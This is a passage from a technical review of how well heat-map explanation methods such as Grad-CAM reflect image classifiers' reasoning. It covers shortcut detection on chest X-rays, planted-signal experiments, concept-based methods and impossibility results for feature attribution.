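Grad-CAM generally located the findings better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Part of that gap is due to the size of the heat map's cells. If each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and a lesion measures 20 by 20, marking exactly the right cell gives an intersection over union of at most 0.39. The hit rate penalizes coarse maps less.

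These results are a good reason not to use such maps to show a doctor where a disease is. They are much weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the comparison, like the box test on ImageNet, doesn't involve the network. A radiologist outlines the whole of an enlarged heart, but a network might rely on only the left edge. An accurate map of that network's evidence would then overlap poorly with the outline.

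The three networks, DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4, normally end in global average pooling and one linear layer, so the averaging fault can't explain poor overlap in maps from the last layer. The poor overlap could instead come from the size of the cells, their wide receptive fields, or the network's actual use of something outside the outline.

Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM's maps fitted better when the network was more confident. Some of the bad maps may have come from X-rays on which the network had not properly detected the disease. Large, obvious findings may also be easier both to classify and to mark. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a masking test on the same X-rays.

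### Cases with a known answer

The surest way to judge a heat map is to use a task for which only one map can be right. Yona and Greenfeld put two small photographs side by side, one from a group of five classes that included "espresso" and one from a second group that included "baboon". They trained a ResNet18 to label each pair with the class from the first group. Its maps, made with plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, marked the espresso and not the baboon, while maps from a network without this training marked both.

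This is close to a known answer, but the network's accuracy was about 77%, so it hadn't fully learned to ignore the second photograph. A map with some heat on the baboon might have been correct for the pictures the network got wrong.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, examined a similar test with a grid of photographs from different classes. It measures how much of a map's positive heat for one class falls on the photograph of that class. Grad-CAM does well on this test. However, an ordinary network can also use the other photographs, so heat on them may be accurate.

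The grid test can penalize a heat map for correctly showing a classifier's mistake. If a grid contained an apple and the sliced cucumber that BagNet-33 mistook for one, the model's map for "Granny Smith" would have heat on the cucumber, and the test would count this against the map. But the cucumber patches did add evidence for "Granny Smith", so a map without that heat would be unfaithful to the model.

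To remove the doubt, Rao and colleagues also disconnected the network so that the score for a class could depend only on the photograph of that class. Any heat elsewhere is then certainly wrong. The experiment with the unseen bottom strip of the picture used the same principle. Grad-CAM has the same weakness here, because averaging the gradients can put heat on a disconnected photograph. HiResCAM keeps the gradients separate, and those for a disconnected photograph would all be zero.

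Rao and colleagues also point out that many comparisons are unfair because they apply Grad-CAM to the last layer and other methods to the pixels. When they evaluated simple gradient methods at the last layer too, some located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Some of Grad-CAM's success in location tests therefore comes from the layer it uses rather than its formula.

Disconnected networks and grids of photographs are both unusual test conditions. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) instead uses computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species. Each bird has five kinds of parts, such as a beak and wings. A program draws the birds, so it can redraw one without its beak and leave no grey patch. Training pictures can include birds with missing parts, so that the network is familiar with them. The fall in the network's score when the beak is removed then shows more cleanly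 how much the beak mattered, and can be compared with the heat on the beak.

Even with perfect control over the picture, the correct amount of heat for one part isn't always well defined. If a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail, deleting only one of them has no effect on the score. Testing the parts separately would therefore make both look unimportant, even though deleting them together would make the score drop sharply.

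## Whether heat maps reveal that a model uses a shortcut

A heat map can help researchers find a shortcut even if some of its cells are inaccurate. If it highlights a hospital's marker on an X-ray, they can check whether the network relies on that marker. Several well-known studies have used maps this way. Experiments with planted shortcuts suggest that maps help much less when nobody knows what to look for.

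### Doctors and nurses

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" describes an early example, a VGG-16 trained to tell doctors from nurses using the top 250 pictures for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on the test set. Its Grad-CAM maps centred on people's faces and hair, and it mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors.

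Men made up 78% of the doctors in the search results, and women made up 93% of the nurses. A program that used only gender would have classified about 86% of these pictures correctly. The developers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%, and the maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

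The original maps showed that faces were worth investigating, but the model could also have been using age, glasses or surgical caps. The pattern of errors pointed to gender. The improvement after retraining suggests that the imbalance in the training pictures mattered, but the improvement would have been the same without the maps. Counting the men and women in the search results would have suggested the same remedy. The case shows that Grad-CAM can draw attention to a familiar kind of bias, which is easier than finding one nobody has thought of.

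### Hospital markers on chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University's network. A classifier trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH can therefore do well just by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

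The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the X-rays only by which hospital they came from gave 0.861. The trained network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone.

To find out which features of an X-ray reveal the hospital it came from, Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They then made CAM maps of 7 by 7 cells for this network. In their examples, the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side.

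But the network didn't need the token. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Some of these cells may have responded to the token from a distance, because their receptive fields are wide. Zech and colleagues suspect that networks can also use subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their X-rays. The example maps don't show how many cells were each enough, because the researchers subtracted each map's mean so that only the most influential regions stood out.

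These maps also describe a network that names hospitals, not one that detects pneumonia. The evidence about pneumonia networks comes from a separate experiment. Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia had an overall rate of 5% in every set, but its distribution between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
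|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the two hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did on Indiana's X-rays. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there had a pneumonia label. Even so, this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, though it doesn't establish that they recognised the hospital by the token.

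### COVID-19 classifiers

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays in the same way as several published systems. The positive X-rays came from one source and the negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did networks tested with stricter labels that counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

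The study made its heat maps with Expected Gradients, not Grad-CAM. Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that uses many real pictures as baselines. The maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. On one positive X-ray, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues also used CycleGAN to train image generators that make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The generators changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added or removed markers and altered the edges. CycleGAN finds differences between two sets of pictures whether or not a given classifier uses them. But the classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite diagnosis, so at least some of the changes affected the diagnosis.

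Editing X-rays by hand gave more direct evidence. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative one and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive X-ray's odds as much, and only four raised the negative one's odds more.

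The maps also suggested a less obvious test. They marked the shoulders on positive X-rays, where they tend to be at the top of the picture, but not on negative ones, where they are slightly lower. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised its predicted odds of being positive about 700-fold, again more than almost all random patches. These figures come from individual examples, but they provide evidence about a specific property of the pictures, which the heat maps alone could not do.

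DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind should be a prerequisite for using such networks in clinics. But in their study, the way the dataset was assembled already gave reason to expect shortcuts, and the markers were easy to recognise once a map highlighted them. A hospital that buys a finished network may have no such reason to expect shortcuts, and any that exist may be harder to recognise on a map.

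### Planted shortcuts

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests the harder situation, in which the user doesn't know about the shortcut. For example, an engineer might receive a network for detecting knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag.

They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis on knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For each task, they added an artificial signal to the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

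To check that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers took pictures that lacked the signal and that the network assigned to classes other than the signal's. They then added the signal and measured the share of pictures that the network reassigned to the signal's class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this share was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for all signals and classes.

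The heat maps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which had done best in an earlier study of shortcuts. Grad-CAM was not among them, so the results don't directly measure how well it reveals shortcuts.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using SSIM, as in the scrambling tests. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. In the table below, which gives the results for hand X-rays, the "ideal map" marks only the signal, and "gradient methods" covers the first three methods:

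| Maps compared | Tag, gradient methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, gradient methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network and ideal map, signal present | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Shortcut network and clean network, signal absent | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Shortcut network and clean network, signal present | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |
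| Clean network and ideal map, signal present | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | – | – |

The first row covers a known signal, so a high value is good. All four methods marked the tag reasonably well, and the results for stripes were similar. They did badly on blur in all three tasks, with values between 0.13 and 0.35. The exact blur figures are uncertain because an appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, with no explanation of the difference.

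### When nobody knows what to look for

The second row of the table covers an engineer who has only pictures without the signal. If the two networks' maps look alike, the engineer cannot detect the shortcut from them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods could not reliably reveal an unknown signal.

That is clearly right for Guided Backpropagation. For the other methods, the maps were only weakly similar by the researchers' own standard, so they did differ. But the paper doesn't report how similar the maps of two clean networks are. If those maps also have an SSIM of about 0.37, the difference has nothing to do with the shortcut. An engineer with a single network also has no second map for comparison, and an unusual map of a hand wouldn't suggest that the problem was a tag.

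The engineer might come across a picture that contains the signal by luck. But if 2% of the pictures have a tag, someone who looks at 20 random maps has about a two in three chance of never seeing one. The map also has to be for the right class. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing it for the class linked to the suspected signal, which again requires the engineer to suspect a signal first.

The last two rows of the table concern false alarms. When a picture contained a tag, the maps of clean networks often highlighted it too. For dog breeds, the clean network's plain gradient map was closer to the ideal map than the shortcut network's, with an SSIM of 0.76 compared with 0.71. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on it. The maps may highlight tags because a tag's sharp edges cause strong responses in the early layers, even if they hardly affect the decision.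 The SSIM scores may be high partly because SSIM gives high values to blank areas, and the ideal map for a small tag is nearly all blank.

Grad-CAM can cause false alarms for a different reason, since its averaging fault could put heat on the cell with the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. For networks with a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the participants had been warned. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the networks.

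The only group with a median below 3 had received a warning and saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user supplies, such as a tag. TCAV can only test for a shortcut that someone has already thought of.

These results help explain why earlier studies were more encouraging. Adebayo and colleagues note that explanations had often succeeded when researchers already knew or suspected the signal. They cite *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), which also found heat map methods ineffective for signals that people can't readily see.

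### The reply: information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that this conclusion is too harsh. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, which takes a heat map and predicts whether it came from a network with a shortcut. The classifier's accuracy is the divergence score. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, which means the classifier found no usable information in the maps.

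For each type of signal, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it. The second classifier learned from the maps of 70 networks of each kind, and the test used the remaining 30. The signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture. The pictures came from two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the heat maps from Integrated Gradients:

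| Signal | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, unaffected classes without the signal | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, unaffected classes without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify shortcut networks almost perfectly even from heat maps of pictures that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class linked to it. Cardozo and colleagues say that these maps show no obvious sign that a person could use.

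The experiment shows that heat maps can contain information about a shortcut even when the signal is absent, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. The second classifier learned from 140 networks with known answers, half of which had the same shortcut it was later tested on. An engineer with one unfamiliar network has no such examples, and couldn't make them without already knowing which shortcut to plant. A better test of unknown shortcuts would be whether a classifier trained on squares can detect stripes, but Cardozo and colleagues don't report this.

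A high score also doesn't mean that the maps identify the shortcut. Training on altered pictures may change a network's maps in some general way, such as making them grainier, and the classifier could detect that change even if the maps contained no information about a square or a stripe. The study didn't test Grad-CAM or realistic photographs.

To support their criticism of the earlier measures, Cardozo and colleagues made up ideal heat maps and completely random ones. Similarity to the correct map, the measure in the first row of the table for hand X-rays, was 1.00 for the ideal maps and 0.97 for the random ones. The divergence score separated them clearly, at 0.82 and 0.51.

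However, this weakness may affect the original results less. Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images have an SSIM below 0.00023, while pairs of random maps in the reply had an SSIM of about 0.996. SSIM approaches 1 when the maps' values are very small compared with the constants in the SSIM formula, so the two teams may have scaled their maps differently.

The two papers are compatible because one is about what people can notice on a map and the other is about what a specially trained program can extract from it. The first question matters more to someone who looks at coloured maps.

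### Shortcuts that have no place of their own

Heat maps more easily reveal a model's reliance on hospital tokens and tags because these are small, visible and away from the relevant anatomy. A blur, a tint or a difference in image compression can affect the whole picture, so a map has no particular place to mark.

This problem remains even if the map is exactly right. Suppose a network ends in global average pooling and its last layer has 49 cells. Four cells over the lungs each add 0.25 points of genuine evidence for pneumonia, for a total of 1 point. A shortcut adds another 2 points.

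If the shortcut is a tag in one corner cell, that cell adds 2 points. After rescaling, the corner cell has a value of 1 and each lung cell only 0.125, so the tag stands out. If the shortcut is a tint across the whole image, each of the 49 cells adds about 0.04 points. Each lung cell now totals 0.29 points and every other cell 0.04. After rescaling, the lung cells have a value of 1 and the others 0.14.

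The second map looks as if it came from a network that examines the lungs, although the tint supplied two thirds of the score. Software that sets the lowest cell to zero would remove the last trace of the tint from the map. A BagNet map could mislead in the same way, since a small patch is enough to detect a tint. But a BagNet user can add up the patch evidence before rescaling. In this example, the 45 cells outside the lungs contribute 1.8 of the 3 points, which would be a good reason to investigate. With Grad-CAM, this check works only before the ReLU, and only where the cells add up to the score.

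Zech and colleagues found a real shortcut of this type. One of their networks correctly identified whether each of 6,254 X-rays came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. Pneumonia rates were 32.8% in the emergency department and 41.1% in the wards, so the department helped predict the disease. The emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and its X-rays had distinctive text and were stored with inverted colours, which made air look white. A heat map could mark the text but could not single out the inversion, which affected every pixel. The researchers noticed these differences only when they looked through the X-rays themselves.

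If a network classifies a photo of a dog by how blurred the background is, an ideal heat map would mark the background. But a viewer would probably conclude that the network was using the scenery behind the dog, because nothing on the map would indicate that the amount of blur mattered.

Other shortcuts are in the same place as the thing the network is supposed to detect. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. Many X-rays labelled with this condition already show a tube, so a network might learn to detect the tube and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. A heat map that highlighted the affected side of the chest would look correct even if the network were detecting the tube.

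Automatic searches for shortcuts can have the same difficulty. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts pictures into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### Testing a suspicion

A hot spot becomes useful evidence when it leads to a testable prediction. If a network uses a hospital's marker to detect pneumonia, adding the marker to other X-rays should raise their pneumonia scores, and removing it from X-rays that have it should lower theirs.

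As a control, DeGrave and colleagues make the same kind of change with random patches of equal size. Without this control, a change in the score might only be due to the edit being unnatural. The test should also cover many pictures. Adebayo and colleagues checked their planted shortcuts by measuring the share of pictures that changed class. This measure is easy to understand but misses effects too small to change the class, so the average change in the class score is worth reporting as well.

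If a shortcut has no particular location in the picture, testing for it requires editing the whole picture. Researchers could invert the colours, blur the background or compress the file more strongly, then check which classes the network predicts more often. If blurring causes errors that don't favour any class, the pictures may just have become harder to recognise. But the network has probably linked blur to a class if it assigns blurred dogs of many breeds to that class. This test doesn't need a heat map, so researchers can run a standard set of edits on thousands of pictures before they suspect a shortcut.

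When Zech and colleagues retrained the network after changing only how pneumonia was distributed between the hospitals, its performance elsewhere changed. The result shows that this type of network will use the shortcut when it helps fit the training data, but it is less direct evidence about a particular network already in use.

Testing a finished network at another hospital is more direct, but a good result there doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient's position in the picture was linked to the diagnosis in both of their datasets, so a network that relied on position could do well at the second hospital without detecting the disease.

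## Why a map of locations underdetermines the model's reasoning

When the hot spot is a hospital's metal token, there is an obvious test to run, because the token offers little information beyond a hint about where the X-ray came from. Most hot regions contain more features that a network could use. A bird's head, for example, has an outline, several colours, an eye and a beak, and the network could be using any of them, alone or together with something elsewhere in the picture.

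A heat map shows which regions mattered to a network, but not which property of a region it used or how. Readers often go from "the head mattered" to "the network recognised the bird by its red stripe", and this inference can be wrong even when every number on the map is correct. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on explanation methods, gives the example of a heat map that correctly marks a mammogram lesion the radiologist has already found but provides no information about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next.

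### Place and property

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem with a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. An ordinary heat map for the network's correct answer was hottest on the head, especially on the black eye and a red stripe. The map did not show whether the network used the colour of these features, their shape or both, or how much they counted compared with the feathers. Maps for other bird species also nearly always highlighted the head or upper body.

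Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), tries to add the missing property. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) but keeps only the share of the class score that passes back through one chosen filter. Each filter therefore gets its own heat map, whose values add up to the filter's contribution. To find out what a filter responds to, Achtibat and colleagues collect the pictures in which it contributed most to a prediction and crop them to the relevant part.

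For the flicker, this produced filters for red spots and black eyes on the head, for dots on the body, and for longer dots and stripes on the wings. The dotted texture contributed the most. The head had stood out on the ordinary map instead, probably because the dots' contribution was spread over a large area. The filter for red spots also responded to a red streak in the tail.

The weak point of this method is how the filters are named. Achtibat and colleagues say that labels such as "red spot" rest on their own subjective understanding of the example pictures. If every example shows a small, round, red mark, the examples can't show whether the filter depends on the colour or the roundness. A heat map leaves the same ambiguity about the whole model. Resolving it for a filter would take an experiment, such as recolouring the spot and measuring the filter's response.

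Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for concepts in combinations of filters instead. They take pictures that the network assigns to one class, including wrongly assigned ones, cut crops from them and record each crop's responses in a late layer. They then search for a small set of patterns that can rebuild these responses by addition alone:

A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

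A contains the responses, W contains the patterns, and U contains the amount of each pattern in each crop. For example, if one pattern is (2, 1, 0) and another is (0, 0, 1), a crop with the responses (4, 2, 3) has 2 units of the first and 3 of the second. CRAFT treats each pattern as a concept. It estimates a concept's importance by varying the amounts and measuring how much of the resulting variation in the network's output is due to that concept.

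In Fel and colleagues' main example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heat map did not show why. Using CRAFT, they found two influential concepts, which they call "dirt" and "ski pants", and they suggest that the network had learned both from pictures of people shovelling. In a test of whether explanations help people predict a network's answers, CRAFT significantly improved people's predictions in two of three scenarios.

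Fel and colleagues acknowledge that concepts that make sense to people aren't necessarily the ones a network uses. Their importance estimate only partly addresses this. It can show that the pattern people interpret as "dirt" affects the score for "shovel", but the pattern could equally be "grey and grainy", which describes the moon's surface at least as well. CRAFT also uses Grad-CAM to locate each concept in the picture, so its maps can have Grad-CAM's faults.

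Naming is a problem partly because the field has no precise definition of a concept, as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out. They used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers on explaining machine learning models, drawn from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 31% of the papers as being about concept-based explanations, the most common topic, but only 11% of all the papers as formally defining their goal. In a spot check of 25 answers, its answers matched the researchers' 88% of the time.

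### Adding and multiplying

Even a reader who knows exactly which properties the network detects can't tell from the map how it combines them. Suppose a network has two feature maps of four cells each. One responds only to the fish and has a single cell of 4, so its mean, a, is 1. The other responds only to the hands, at a different place, and its mean, b, is also 1. One network computes the score for "tench" as a + b and another as 2ab:

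| | a + b | 2ab |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 2 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM value at the fish and at the hands | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Same values after rescaling | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Score after removing a | 1 | 0 |

The gradient of a + b with respect to a is 1, and the gradient of 2ab is 2b, which is 2 here. The second network's map is therefore twice as strong, but rescaling removes that difference. A network can also require both features without multiplying them. A single ReLU unit that computes 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1) gives 2 when both features are present, 0 when either is missing, and the same Grad-CAM map.

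Better gradient methods don't distinguish the two networks either. HiResCAM produces the same map as Grad-CAM for both, because the gradients within each feature map are equal. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline assigns 1 point to a and 1 point to b in both networks. In the second network, the product, the gradient with respect to a is 2b, which rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input and so averages 1. The two attributions add up to the score of 2, as completeness requires, but removing a from this network lowers the score by 2 points, not 1.

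A BagNet's class score only adds up the evidence from different patches, so the model can't compute the interaction term 2ab if the fish and the hands are too far apart for any patch to overlap both. Brendel and Bethge's interaction test is based on this property. The heat map doesn't show this limit, so a user has to know it from the model's design.

### Simulations with known rules

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested heat maps on networks whose rule they had chosen. Their black pictures of 64 by 64 pixels contain up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a box 10 pixels wide and a box 4 pixels wide. They labelled the pictures by seven rules, two simple ones that depend on a single object, such as the large box, and five that involve several objects. One of the five gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present. Another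 depends on the small box if the large one is present, and otherwise on the letter.

Kim and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for each rule and checked it on new pictures with every relevant combination of objects. Comparing pictures that differed in just one object let them confirm which objects the network's answer depended on. They then measured what fraction of each heat map's total lay on those objects and counted more than half as a success.

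Most methods, including Grad-CAM, passed on average under the simple rules. All methods did worse under the complex rules. Integrated Gradients and a few others still narrowly passed on average, while Grad-CAM dropped further. Only one method succeeded for every combination of objects under a complex rule, and it did so for only one rule. AlexNet and VGG-16 showed the same trend, and using photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds made the results worse.

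These failures are partly errors of location, since the maps put heat on objects that didn't matter. Some of Grad-CAM's shortfall may also come from the size of its cells, because a box 4 pixels wide is smaller than a cell in many networks. But even maps from Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in the test, marked essentially every object under every rule, so a user who didn't know the rule couldn't have worked it out from them.

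Even a perfect map would not have revealed some of the rules. The second complex rule gives the label 0 when the large box is present and the small one is missing, so the small box's absence is part of the reason for the label. Kim and colleagues count only the large box as the correct place for heat in this case. They could hardly include the small box, because an object that isn't in the picture has no pixels to mark.

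### One attribution, different networks

A heat map of 49 numbers can't determine the millions of weights in a ResNet-50, so different networks can produce the same map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods, networks with the same map can differ in the respect that a user wants to know about.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the number it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

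A case with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose the feature is the brightness of a watermark, which is 1 in the picture and 0 in the baseline. With only one feature, completeness leaves no choice about its number, which has to be the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Here are three networks whose output changes in straight lines between the brightness levels shown:

| | Output at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Number assigned |
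|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Network 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Networks 1 and 2 get the same number, although the first ignores small changes to the watermark and the second reacts strongly to them. Networks 1 and 3 behave identically near the actual picture but get different numbers. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the picture and any number, some network has both.

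Suppose a user now wants to decide between two hypotheses from the assigned numbers alone, for instance that a small change to the watermark has no effect or that it raises the score. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all networks that fit the first hypothesis, that the user accepts it. Sensitivity is the corresponding figure for the second hypothesis. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

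A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no way of reading the numbers can guarantee a better trade-off.

The theorem also requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. The possible networks must include ones made of a few straight pieces, like those in the table, which ReLU networks can easily reproduce.

This result concerns the worst case, so ordinary training may still tend to produce networks for which the numbers are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on three datasets of small images, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing. So did plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which the theorem doesn't cover. However, the tests were on single pixels, and people read heat maps by region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments provide little evidence about how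 often a reader would be wrong about a whole region.

The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM is generally neither complete nor linear. This exemption is hardly an advantage. In the earlier network with an unused bottom row, a complete and linear method would have given the bottom right cell 0, but Grad-CAM gave it heat. The networks a + b and 2ab show that Grad-CAM can also hide a difference in reasoning.

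The theorem also doesn't apply to the last step of a BagNet, or of a network that ends the way CAM requires, if we treat the cells as the features. That step is a plain weighted sum, which is too simple to meet the theorem's condition on the networks, and the cells' contributions describe it correctly. The condition can hold for the many layers between the pixels and a cell.

### Similar accuracy, different maps

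In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (April 2026), Re Depaolini and Hasson tested whether networks that do a task about equally well have maps that agree, and whether that agreement reveals what the task requires. The task was to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures look to people, as measured by average ratings from 25 participants. The researchers left out pictures whose prompts asked for something unrealistic, such as an illustration, and kept 1,367.

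They took six pretrained networks, froze their weights, and trained a small network on top of each to predict the ratings. They did this ten times per network, with different random starting weights and a different division of the pictures into training and test sets. Before making Grad-CAM maps from a late convolutional layer, they removed feature maps that made the predictions for the test pictures worse. The last two columns give the average correlation between the ten versions of each network:

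| Network | Correlation with people's ratings | Agreement of predictions | Agreement of Grad-CAM maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins (a ResNet trained without labels) | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The high agreement in the last column is partly due to the frozen weights. All ten versions of a network start with the same feature maps, so their Grad-CAM maps are different weighted sums of largely the same grids. Even so, agreement in predictions was a poor guide to agreement in maps. DenseNet161's versions agreed more closely than VGG16's in their predictions but much less closely in their maps.

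Grad-CAM maps from different networks agreed only weakly to moderately on average, though they agreed strongly for some pictures. The low agreement isn't limited to Grad-CAM, since maps from an occlusion test had average correlations near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks.

It also doesn't prove that any of the maps is wrong, since the networks may really have used different evidence. The study offers some support for this. People's ratings of authenticity and of picture quality were closely related, and the VGG networks' predictions tracked quality. Once Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part that quality could explain, the VGG predictions had almost no relationship with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps also differed from the others'. Averaging the predictions of all 60 versions gave a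 correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings, better than any single network. Part of that gain probably comes from random errors cancelling out, but it is also consistent with the networks using partly different evidence.

The networks' correlations with people's ratings range from 0.50 to 0.63, so the study is not a clean comparison of equally accurate networks. Among the better ones, Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 are the closest in accuracy. Re Depaolini and Hasson's conclusion is mainly about people. They conclude that a network's map is weak evidence of the cues people use, even when the network predicts human judgments well. The study is also a reason not to treat one network's map as showing how the task has to be done.

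Someone can alter a network so that its Grad-CAM map changes while its predictions stay the same.

### The map as a hypothesis

A defender of heat maps can accept all of this and reply that a map only needs to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test by experimenting on the network. For example, the networks a + b and 2ab have the same rescaled map, but researchers can tell them apart by removing a from each.

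The map helps by reducing the number of experiments. A 7-by-7 map has 1,176 pairs of regions that could interact, and more than 500 trillion combinations of any size. If the map correctly narrows the candidates to five regions, only 32 combinations need to be tried.

Bilodeau and colleagues give this defence some mathematical support. They prove that running the network on enough altered inputs can answer the kind of question that complete and linear methods can't, provided there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time for one feature. Ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, require roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.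 A reliable way of choosing what to test would therefore be very useful.

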